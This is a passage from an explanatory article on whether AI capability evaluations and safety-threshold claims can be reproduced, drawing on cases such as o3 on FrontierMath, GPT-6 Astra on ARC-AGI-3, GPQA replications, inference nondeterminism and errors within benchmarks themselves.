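# Reproducing AI capability evaluations and the safety threshold claims built on them

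## What it means to reproduce an evaluation result

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The testers give the model a set of tasks, such as finding a security flaw in a program or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, score its attempts and report how often it succeeded. Developers test their own models before release, and outside groups, including government institutes, run other tests. Developers use the scores in applying their safety frameworks, documents that define levels of dangerous capability and commit the developer to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences.

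Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, reporting its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The card often contains a threshold claim, which says whether the model is below a stated level of dangerous capability, above it, or not clearly below it. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate such claims from benchmark scores. "The model answers 80% of these questions" describes a measurement, while "the model is below the threshold" means that others may treat it as safe enough in that respect. They argue that disclosure gets worse as the stakes rise. Researchers can usually get the code, the trained model and a fixed test set for an ordinary image-classification result, but they get only some prose and no protocol for a claim that outside testers found the model gave no dangerous help with weapons. This ranking of disclosure is their own judgement, based in part on published transparency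 indexes.

Checking a threshold claim means reproducing a result, but machine-learning researchers use "reproduce" for quite different activities. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers and sorted them into eight topics, from rerunning one's own code to keeping old software working.

### Outcome, analysis and interpretation

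In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen (2020) distinguishes an experiment's outcome from the analysis, which investigators compute from the outcome, and the interpretation, which is the conclusion they draw from the analysis. He attributes part of the confusion about reproducibility to people using "result" for both the outcome and the conclusion. He calls an experiment reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions from it by following the documentation that the original investigators shared.

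Take an invented evaluation. A developer gives its model 100 hacking tasks, one attempt at each, and has announced that a success rate of 50% or more would count as dangerous. The outcome consists of 100 transcripts (a transcript is the full record of what the model did in one run) and 100 marks of solved or failed. Suppose the model solves 20 tasks. The analysis is the summary score of 20% with its 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well, here about 13% to 29%. The interpretation is "below the threshold". Gundersen's three degrees then look like this:

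| Degree | What has to match | A second team's run of the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reproduction | The raw results | The model solves the same 20 tasks and fails the same 80 |
| Analysis reproduction | The analysis and the conclusion from it | The model solves 23 tasks, some of them different ones, and the same interval calculation still ends well under 50% |
| Interpretation reproduction | The conclusion | The team gives marks for partial progress, analyses them in its own way and still concludes "below" |

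Reproducing an outcome requires the model to solve the same tasks, not just get the same score. Two runs can both score 20 out of 100 but solve different tasks. If the model had a one-in-five chance of solving each task, two runs would have only about four solved tasks in common. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the requirement to an "adequately similar" outcome. That is sensible for systems with built-in randomness, but someone then has to state how similar is adequate.

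In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD, Gundersen ranks degrees of reproducibility by how far their findings generalise. Interpretation ranks highest because a conclusion that survives new data and a new analysis depends less on the details of either. For threshold claims, this ranking holds only if the second test could have produced the opposite result. A team that gives the model a poor prompt and no tools might see it solve only three tasks, conclude that it is below the threshold, and so reproduce the developer's interpretation without having tested much.

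*What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) uses a rival set of terms. Methods reproducibility means the original team described enough for others to repeat the procedure exactly. Results reproducibility means others repeat it closely and get the same results. Inferential reproducibility means others reach the same scientific conclusion, by reanalysis or by a study of their own.

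In *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026) prefer Gundersen's definition to the one adopted by the US National Academies, which requires the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Under the Academies' definition, a team that reaches the same finding with new code or new data has not reproduced it. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen also define "independent" as having no conflict of interest and no access to information limited to the original investigators. Read strictly, this rules out an evaluator whom the developer pays, and probably one who reads confidential files under contract. Such an evaluator may well catch errors, but everyone else has to trust their account of what they saw and cannot repeat the check.

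### What the original team shared

How fully an outsider can reproduce a result depends on what the original team shared. Gundersen sorts reproduction attempts into four types by the documentation they use: text alone (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3), or text, code and data (R4). The data can include the outcome if the original team published it. He combines these labels with the degrees of reproducibility, so OR4 means the same outcome from the full materials and IR1 means the same conclusion from only a written description.

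*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) uses a 1998 study as an example. In that study, Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that one type of neural network classified handwritten digits more accurately than another. They shared the paper and the images but no code, so anyone who repeats the comparison has to write the networks afresh, which makes the attempt type R3. If the new networks misclassify different digits but the same comparison of error rates still favours the same type of network, the attempt is AR3. If the investigators use a different measure of accuracy and that type still does better, it is IR3. No attempt can qualify as OR3, because LeCun's team never published which label each network gave to each image.

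To establish that two evaluation outcomes match, somebody has to compare them. If the original team keeps its outcome private, nobody outside that team can know whether a second team matched it, even if the two agree on every task. Outcomes usually do stay private. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which only 4% of AI studies shared theirs.

A system card by itself is R1 documentation. If it reports that the model solved 20 of 100 tasks and spends a page on the method, an outsider can build similar tasks and see whether the conclusion holds. If the developer also publishes the harness (the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries), the outsider's reproduction is R2. If the developer publishes the tasks and transcripts instead, it is R3, and if the developer publishes all three, it is R4.

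According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers mostly publish scores, summaries and selected examples, which are too little for an independent researcher to rerun the evaluation. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment, and which two outside bodies evaluated. They consider this the most cooperative disclosure then observable, but they still found redactions in key sections and heavy reliance on internal methods. For material too dangerous to publish, they propose tiers of restricted disclosure. Some safety frameworks don't mention third-party replication at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the frameworks item by item, gives one developer of coding models 0% on replication for this reason.

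Gundersen's scheme also does not fully cover frontier models. In his examples, the system being tested is typically a program that the researchers wrote and could share as code. A frontier model usually runs on its developer's servers. Even with the full text, code and data, a team that cannot query the model cannot rerun the evaluation and can only redo the analysis of the published transcripts.

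### Reproducing a test and corroborating a hypothesis

Gundersen distinguishes reproducing an experiment from corroborating a hypothesis, which investigators do by designing new and different experiments. For example, physicists tested general relativity by measuring how the Sun deflects light and, separately, by looking for galaxies that act as gravitational lenses. Repeating the solar measurement by the same method would have made them surer of that measurement but, on his account, would have added no evidence for the theory.

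In the invented evaluation, the 100 tasks are one experiment testing the hypothesis that the model lacks a dangerous level of hacking ability. A second team that runs the same tasks, or fresh tasks built to the same recipe, checks whether the test gives the result the developer reported. A team that has the model attack a simulated company network, or measures how much faster human attackers work with its help, gathers new evidence about the danger. If the 100 tasks were too artificial to reveal the ability, even a flawless rerun will produce the same misleading 20%. An alarming result from the simulated network, in turn, would not prove that the developer miscounted.

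This distinction is perhaps a little too sharp. Reproduction can also change how much people believe the hypothesis, since someone who doubted it because they suspected a bug in the original run should believe it more after a clean rerun. Once nobody doubts the original run, Gundersen is right that only a different experiment helps.

### Why exact reruns fail

An exact rerun means the same tasks on the same model with the same setup and settings. For a small open program this may take an afternoon. For a frontier model there are several obstacles, any one of which is enough:

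- Developers often test a checkpoint, one saved version of a model, that differs from the version they release, and they withdraw released versions after a time.
- Evaluators keep tasks secret so that the answers do not leak into training data, or because the tasks themselves contain dangerous information.
- Models choose their words partly at random, which is why Anthropic runs several trials of each task in its own tests of AI agents.
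- The hardware and software that serve a model can introduce small numerical differences even when the settings are identical.
- A test with a large budget (the tokens, attempts, time or money that the testers allow the model) can cost more than an outside group has.
- Where the test measures how well people perform with a model's help, new participants behave differently and the old ones have already seen the tasks.

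Machine learning results were hard to reproduce before anyone worried about safety thresholds. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one deep-learning model produced test accuracies ranging from 9% to 99%. Snelleman and colleagues describe a similar problem in a seventeenth-century dispute over Christiaan Huygens's report that water stayed suspended in a vacuum where it should have fallen. Only two machines could produce the effect, and Robert Boyle could not reproduce it from the written account. The remedy was to bring Huygens to the laboratory. An outside evaluator who needs the developer's engineers present to make the harness work is in much the same position as Boyle.

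### The parts of a threshold claim

An outsider who can't rerun an evaluation exactly can at most reach the same verdict by a similar route, and only if the claim is definite enough to disagree with. People who certify measuring instruments face a related problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, covers how to decide whether an item meets a requirement when the measurement is uncertain, such as whether a sample of waste water contains no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. Its scheme can be adapted to AI models by dividing a claim into five parts: the tested system, the measured quantity, the cut-off, the decision rule and the verdict.

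The tested system consists of the model checkpoint, the harness, the budget, any safeguards that were switched on, and the elicitation, which is the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance. A week of improving prompts and tools can raise a score considerably without any change to the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that researchers state, beside each claim, the uncertainty that comes from changing checkpoints and from elicitation choices.

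The measured quantity, such as the share of tasks that the model solves at the first attempt, is nearly always a proxy for what people fear. Metrologists also use proxies, as when they infer the length of a steel block from a micrometer reading. OIML's guide, however, covers only items with a single measurable property that has, for practical purposes, one true value. Length is such a property, but it is much less clear that "hacking ability" is, so a team can reproduce a score exactly and still dispute what it measures.

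The cut-off can be a number, like the 50% in the invented case, or a description. For example, a model reaches a threshold Anthropic set for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it would give people with only a basic technical or scientific education significant help in acquiring, making or using such a weapon. Somebody has to judge which test scores would amount to significant help. A cut-off can also change. A framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lets the developer, with its board's approval, raise its threshold over time and change the benchmarks behind it. An outsider needs to know which version of the cut-off applied on the day of the verdict.

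The decision rule connects the score to the verdict. OIML defines it as a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. The guide distinguishes the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value, and calls the gap between them a guard band. A developer with a cut-off of 50% might declare a model below the cut-off only if it scores 40% or less, which leaves a guard band of ten percentage points. The width is a policy choice, since a wider band restricts more harmless models but lets fewer dangerous ones through. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, the body that accredits British testing laboratories, explains in an appendix why simple acceptance criteria, such as a bare pass mark, cannot define a valid decision rule on their own.

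Without a stated rule, honest readers can reach different verdicts from the same score. Suppose the model solves 45 of the 100 tasks, which gives a confidence interval from 36% to 55%. One reader concludes that the model is below the 50% threshold, and another objects that the evidence also fits a success rate of 52%. Gundersen treats an experiment as inconclusive when researchers cannot agree on how to interpret its analysis. If the developer had written down a rule before the test, it would have settled the disagreement, or at least readers would be arguing about the rule instead.

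### "Below", "above" and "cannot rule out"

The three possible verdicts need different evidence. "Below" requires an upper bound, the highest success rate that still fits the evidence, of less than the 50% cut-off. "Above" requires a lower bound of more than 50%. "Cannot rule out" requires only that the testers did not show "below". On 100 tasks with a 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, a score of 40 or less supports "below" and a score of 60 or more supports "above". A score from 41 to 59 establishes neither, and a cautious developer reports "cannot rule out".

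This makes "cannot rule out" an easy verdict to reach. Suppose the testers use only ten tasks and the model solves two. The score is still 20%, but the interval now runs from 6% to 51%, and the upper bound is over the cut-off. Any team that tests too little will reach the same verdict, so agreement among several teams on "cannot rule out" may reflect only the small size of their tests.

Showing that a model's capability is below a threshold takes more than a confidence interval, which covers only chance. OIML's guide assumes that the people measuring have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognise, and poor elicitation is a systematic effect that lowers the score. If an outside team with a better harness gets the model to 65%, the developer's "below" verdict no longer holds, however narrow its interval was. A score of 30% from a team with a worse harness would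 not overturn an "above" verdict. An upper bound on what a model can do therefore has to include an allowance for better elicitation, and no statistical formula supplies that allowance.

Anthropic used the "cannot rule out" verdict when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It reported that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks related to CBRN weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* says Anthropic released the model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed" and leaves open removing the extra protections if further tests show that the model has not passed the threshold. The designation is precautionary. Anthropic treats the model as above the threshold because it cannot rule that out, so it would be a mistake to cite the designation as a measurement showing that Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

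A verdict that a model is below a threshold can also rest largely on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold for AI research and development. In the same statement, it conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". An outside team with every transcript from such an assessment could still fail to reproduce the verdict because it judged the evidence differently.

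### Distance from the cut-off

Even with every part of the claim stated, some verdicts are far easier to reproduce than others. Go back to the 100 tasks and take the crudest rule: 50 or more solved means "dangerous", and 49 or fewer means "below". Assume that the model has the same chance *p* of solving each task, independently of the others. The probability that a run reaches the cut-off is then

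P(50 or more solved) = Σ C(100, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 50 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 100. A model with a true rate of 20% solves about 20 tasks, with a standard deviation of 4. A score of 50 lies more than seven standard deviations away, and the probability of reaching it is less than one in a billion, so practically every rerun gives "below". A model with a true rate of 48% solves about 48, with a standard deviation of 5, and it scores 50 or more in about 38% of reruns. Two competent teams that each test this model once will give the same verdict only about 53% of the time.

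The rule based on intervals looks steadier at first:

| True success rate | 50 or more solved (crude rule) | "Below" (40 or fewer) | "Cannot rule out" (41 to 59) | "Above" (60 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | practically never | practically always | practically never | practically never |
| 40% | 3% | 54% | 46% | practically never |
| 48% | 38% | 7% | 92% | 1% |

The 48% model now gets "cannot rule out" on most reruns. But the 40% model, which the crude rule handled well, now gets each verdict about half the time. A guard band changes which mistakes are likely and moves the unstable region without removing it. Using more tasks does shrink the region. With 1,000 tasks, the 48% model would score at least 50% in only about 11% of runs.

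The percentages above assume that the model has the same chance of solving every task. If it always solves the same 48 tasks and always fails the other 52, it scores 48 on every rerun of that set. The percentages apply to new tasks of the same kind, or to tasks where success on each is close to a toss-up. Real test sets fall somewhere between these two cases, so scores will tend to vary less when the original tasks are rerun than when new ones are used.

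Differences in method are also less likely to change a verdict when the score is far from the cut-off. If a second team's better harness lifts the 20% model to 30%, the interval rule still gives "below" in about 99 runs out of 100. The same ten-point gain for a model at 38% would nearly always change "below" to "cannot rule out". If a developer publishes the verdict without the score, outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so they cannot judge whether a rough repeat with other tasks would fairly test the claim.

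## Repeating benchmark scores for o3 and GPT-6 Astra

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and independent groups run the well-known ones on most major new models. Few benchmark scores are enough on their own to show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. But outsiders can repeat benchmarks more easily than most safety tests, so they offer the best evidence on how often a second team reproduces a developer's published score, and on what went wrong when it didn't.

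### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. The research institute Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it could solve over 25% of the problems, when the next-best model solved 2%. After OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, Epoch tested the released version and found that it solved about 10%, as Candid.Technology reported.

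Epoch's Elliot Glazer pointed out that OpenAI had announced two figures for o3, one 10% or lower and the other 25% or higher. Epoch's result agrees with the lower figure and conflicts only with the higher one, which made the news. Glazer wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher figure meant. It might have come from extreme amounts of computation, tools, a better harness or a majority vote over many answers, and he was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the model.

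In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page that documents the institute's method, Epoch says the gap "might be" due to a more powerful harness at OpenAI, more computation at the time of answering, or a different set of problems. The version of the model may have differed too. The evidence for these four differences is uneven:

| Difference | December 2024 | April 2025 | What is known |
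|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Preview version | Released version | OpenAI confirmed that the two are different models, but it was talking about tests on another benchmark |
| Computation | "Aggressive" settings, amount undisclosed | Settings open to the public | OpenAI indicated that the released model does not offer the preview's level |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own | They differed; only OpenAI knows whether its harness was stronger |
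| Problems | Probably an early set of 180 | A later set of 290 | They differed, since Epoch finished the later set only in February 2025 |

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, used the word "aggressive" when he announced the 25%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation about the model. ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes puzzle benchmarks, had tested the preview in December on its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with much more. The released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting, and at its high setting it returned too few answers for ARC Prize to score it. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had also tuned the released model for chat and other products. The FrontierMath figure dates from the same month as the preview, so it probably came from that model or a closely related one, but OpenAI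 did not say so in its confirmation.

The gap is too large to be explained by chance. A score of 25% on 180 problems has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 3 percentage points, and a score of 10% on 290 problems has one of about 2, so the two scores are roughly four standard errors apart. If the later set kept the earlier problems, the added problems can't explain the whole gap either. A model that solved 25% of the original 180, or about 45 problems, would still score about 16% on the 290 even if it solved none of the added ones.

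The remaining possible causes are the model, the computation and the harness, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Epoch's later experience makes computation a plausible cause. In November 2025 it raised its token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running into the limit (a token is a word or piece of a word), though those models were newer than o3. Only OpenAI could separate the effects, by running the released model in its December harness or the preview in Epoch's. OpenAI also owns the 300 original problems and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Readers therefore have to trust that none of them reached the training data.

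OpenAI claimed that some version of o3, with enough computation, could solve over 25% of the problems. Epoch's test showed that this claim was a poor guide to the product OpenAI released four months later, though the test did not refute it.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The second case has fewer unknowns because a single outside tester produced both numbers. On 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

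The harnesses differ in what the model can remember between moves. With the Standard harness, all models play through one basic interface, and each model chooses what to write down for its later moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasoned privately before each move, and the harness discarded that reasoning afterward. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest moves.

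The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the record gets too long, it replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI tried the same two changes with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra point the same way at every level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

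| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter harness, but changes it by 45 points with the Standard harness. More effort does not always help, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. That result may be real or due to luck, and we cannot tell which from the table because ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once and not to average.

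An outsider could not easily settle it either. ARC Prize publishes its code and replays of its runs, and anyone can test a model on the public games, but it shows the semi-private games behind these scores only to the companies whose models it tests. The 12 runs also cost about $360,000 in total, and each exceeded ARC Prize's stated limit of $10,000 per run.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, so Astra's 62.7% on that harness should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits making this mistake in its own launch coverage. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Any programmer can switch those features on, so this is a real capability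 of the product. Neither score shows that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and ARC Prize says it makes no such claim.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep a plain harness, because a specialized one can contain a human's solution to the task. The Decoder reported that in one test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This concern applies less to the Provider Adapter harness, whose memory features are not specific to any game.

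The higher score usually matters more for a safety threshold, because a finding that a model is below the threshold must still hold when the model is tested with a better harness. Two documented settings raised Astra's score by more than 35 points at every level of effort.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that the company had changed five metrics within hours. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Noise of that size could explain the change from 4.2% to 2%, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. Two Stanford researchers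 noted that the system card does not give the number of questions in the hallucination test, which a reader needs to calculate how much the rate should vary by chance.

OpenAI may have made one of the changes simply by switching to the better of two effort settings. A draft it sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort. The published post gave a figure close to ARC Prize's 99.9% for high effort, and it includes a note that scores are the maximum at any effort level.

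### Where published scores hold up

Developers' scores appear to be more reliable on a simpler kind of test than in these two cases. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI tested one model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the published scores. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight gaps was statistically significant. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch found 84.5%.

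The comparison is evidence against large exaggerations, but it would have missed small ones. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate a score by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to stand out. Those errors also appear to include the uncertainty from having only 198 questions. That uncertainty matters little when both sides used the same questions, so the test is more lenient than it looks. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers (Mistral's came from a third party), and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. This could easily be due to chance, and any bias would be small.

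The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not among the eight, is a clear exception. Anthropic claimed that it scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI ran it 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch suspects that the settings differed but could not trace the cause, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

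Scores on tests like GPQA Diamond reproduce fairly well because the questions and answers are fixed, so a second team has to choose only a prompt and a few settings. Epoch AI reports in its newsletter that four widely used testing programs all phrase the GPQA prompt differently, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with nothing changed varied by about as much.

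In an agent test, the model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A team repeating the test also has to match the tools, the rules for when to stop, and the computer environment. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, Epoch reports that changing the harness alone (the software that connects the model to its tools) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The environment can also fail. OpenAI managed to run only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

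Small differences in per-step accuracy also build up over long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of such tasks. If a slightly worse harness lowers that accuracy to 98%, the model finishes only about 36%. The same change on a one-step question would lower the score by one percentage point. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

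Agent tests need more documentation than question-and-answer tests but tend to get less. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers on how much they disclose about a test run, where 1 means a competent reader could attempt a faithful rerun. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or short coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what its runs cost, and none identified the exact software environment in a way that later updates could not alter. The averages are rough because one person did all the scoring in a single pass, but those two omissions hardly depend on the scorer's judgement.

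### Why identical requests get different answers

Even a team with every setting right may not get the same answers. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token and, in ordinary use, picks partly at random among those with high scores. At temperature zero it always takes the highest, so identical requests ought to give identical text. On most commercial services they don't, for reasons that start with the arithmetic:

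1. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. As a result, the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the rounding wipes out the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.
2. Each token's score is the product of a very large number of such additions. To save time, the hardware splits long sums into parts and then combines them.
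3. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch. How it splits the sums can depend on the size of the batch, and so on how many other people are using the service at that moment.
4. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores at a busy time and at a quiet one. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one comes first.
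5. The model bases each new token on all the text so far. After one different token, the rest of the answer can go another way.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, demonstrated this in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". When the team replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this fix increased the time a job took from 26 seconds to 42.

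The experiment shows that this variation results from a choice about speed and cost, and that a developer could switch it off for an evaluation. An outsider who sends requests to a company's servers cannot switch it off and does not know how busy the servers are. The variation often has little effect on scores because different wordings can be equally correct, as with the answers about Feynman's birthplace. In an agent test, however, a different word can change the command that the agent runs.

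Differences between providers matter more. Several companies may offer the same open model, and Epoch found that some cut answers short and some set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. Epoch also found that one provider ignored the reasoning effort setting, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Evaluators who count every failed request as a wrong answer will measure the provider's faults along with the model's ability.

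A model can get the same score in two runs without solving all the same problems. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, once through OpenAI's web app and once in its own harness, and the model solved six of the 48 problems each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs together solved eight distinct problems, so only four were solved in both. Because the harness also changed between runs, randomness in the model may not fully explain the difference.

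### Limits that look like inability

A test's limit on output length can also make a capable model look incapable. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited his own earlier study, in which language models had to describe the structure of written instructions in a strict data format called JSON. He gave 11 models the same prompt under two output limits. Eight of them produced invalid output when limited to 1,500 tokens, but all 11 produced valid output when the limit was 8,000.

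All eight had hit the limit before they finished. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning counts toward the limit. This is probably not the full explanation, because one model that reasoned at some length still finished within the tight limit. Sarkar tried only one prompt. He introduced the 1,500-token limit for the audit, so it did not cause any failure in his original study.

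An early version of Sarkar's study concluded that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were "structurally" inaccessible. He suspects that the failures came from a time limit in his own program, which gave up on any request that took over 60 seconds and recorded it as a failed connection. He withdrew the finding but could not confirm the cause, because the provider had since retired the models. The provider also retired four of the eight models in his main results within ten weeks of the measurements. He could still check much of his analysis because he had saved 293 raw outputs.

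A second team that used the same 1,500-token limit would very likely have seen the same eight failures. In simulated cyberattacks, too, models get further when they have more tokens.

### Results that reproduce and are wrong

Faults in the tasks themselves are harder to notice, because every team that runs the benchmark uses the same tasks. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, it had second reviewers check a random sample of problems and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version the next month, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

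Both o3 scores, 25% and 10%, therefore come from problem sets with many faulty items, as do the scores of every other model on the early versions. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, however many times the evaluation is rerun. Epoch had already found in January 2026 that, because of a fault in its grading program, GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had received no credit for a Tier 4 problem they had solved.

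Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. People who had used FrontierMath to find the best model were therefore mostly right. But a threshold claim depends on the score rather than the ranking, and the errors had made every model's score too low. Errors of this kind in a test of a dangerous ability would make models look safer than they are.

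SWE-bench Verified has faults that can make scores too high or too low. Each of its 500 problems comes with automatic tests that check whether a model has fixed the software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% rate is weak evidence of how common such tests are among the other 362.

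OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise a score without any gain in skill. A model that remembers the original repair may pass a flawed test that rejects other correct repairs. The two faults can partly cancel out, so a score may look plausible and stay the same on every rerun even though readers can't tell how much of it reflects skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

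## Re-analysing METR's time-horizon runs

Rerunning a benchmark does not expose a fault that every run shares. A fault in the analysis is easier to find if the original team publishes its recorded results, because outsiders can then change one step of the analysis on the same runs and see how far the score moves. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes such results for its best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, since it is usually several times faster than the person when it succeeds.

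### From timed people to a curve

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the models and have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean is. If METR has no successful time for a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. This happens most with long tasks. In January 2026, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human times (METR, 2026).

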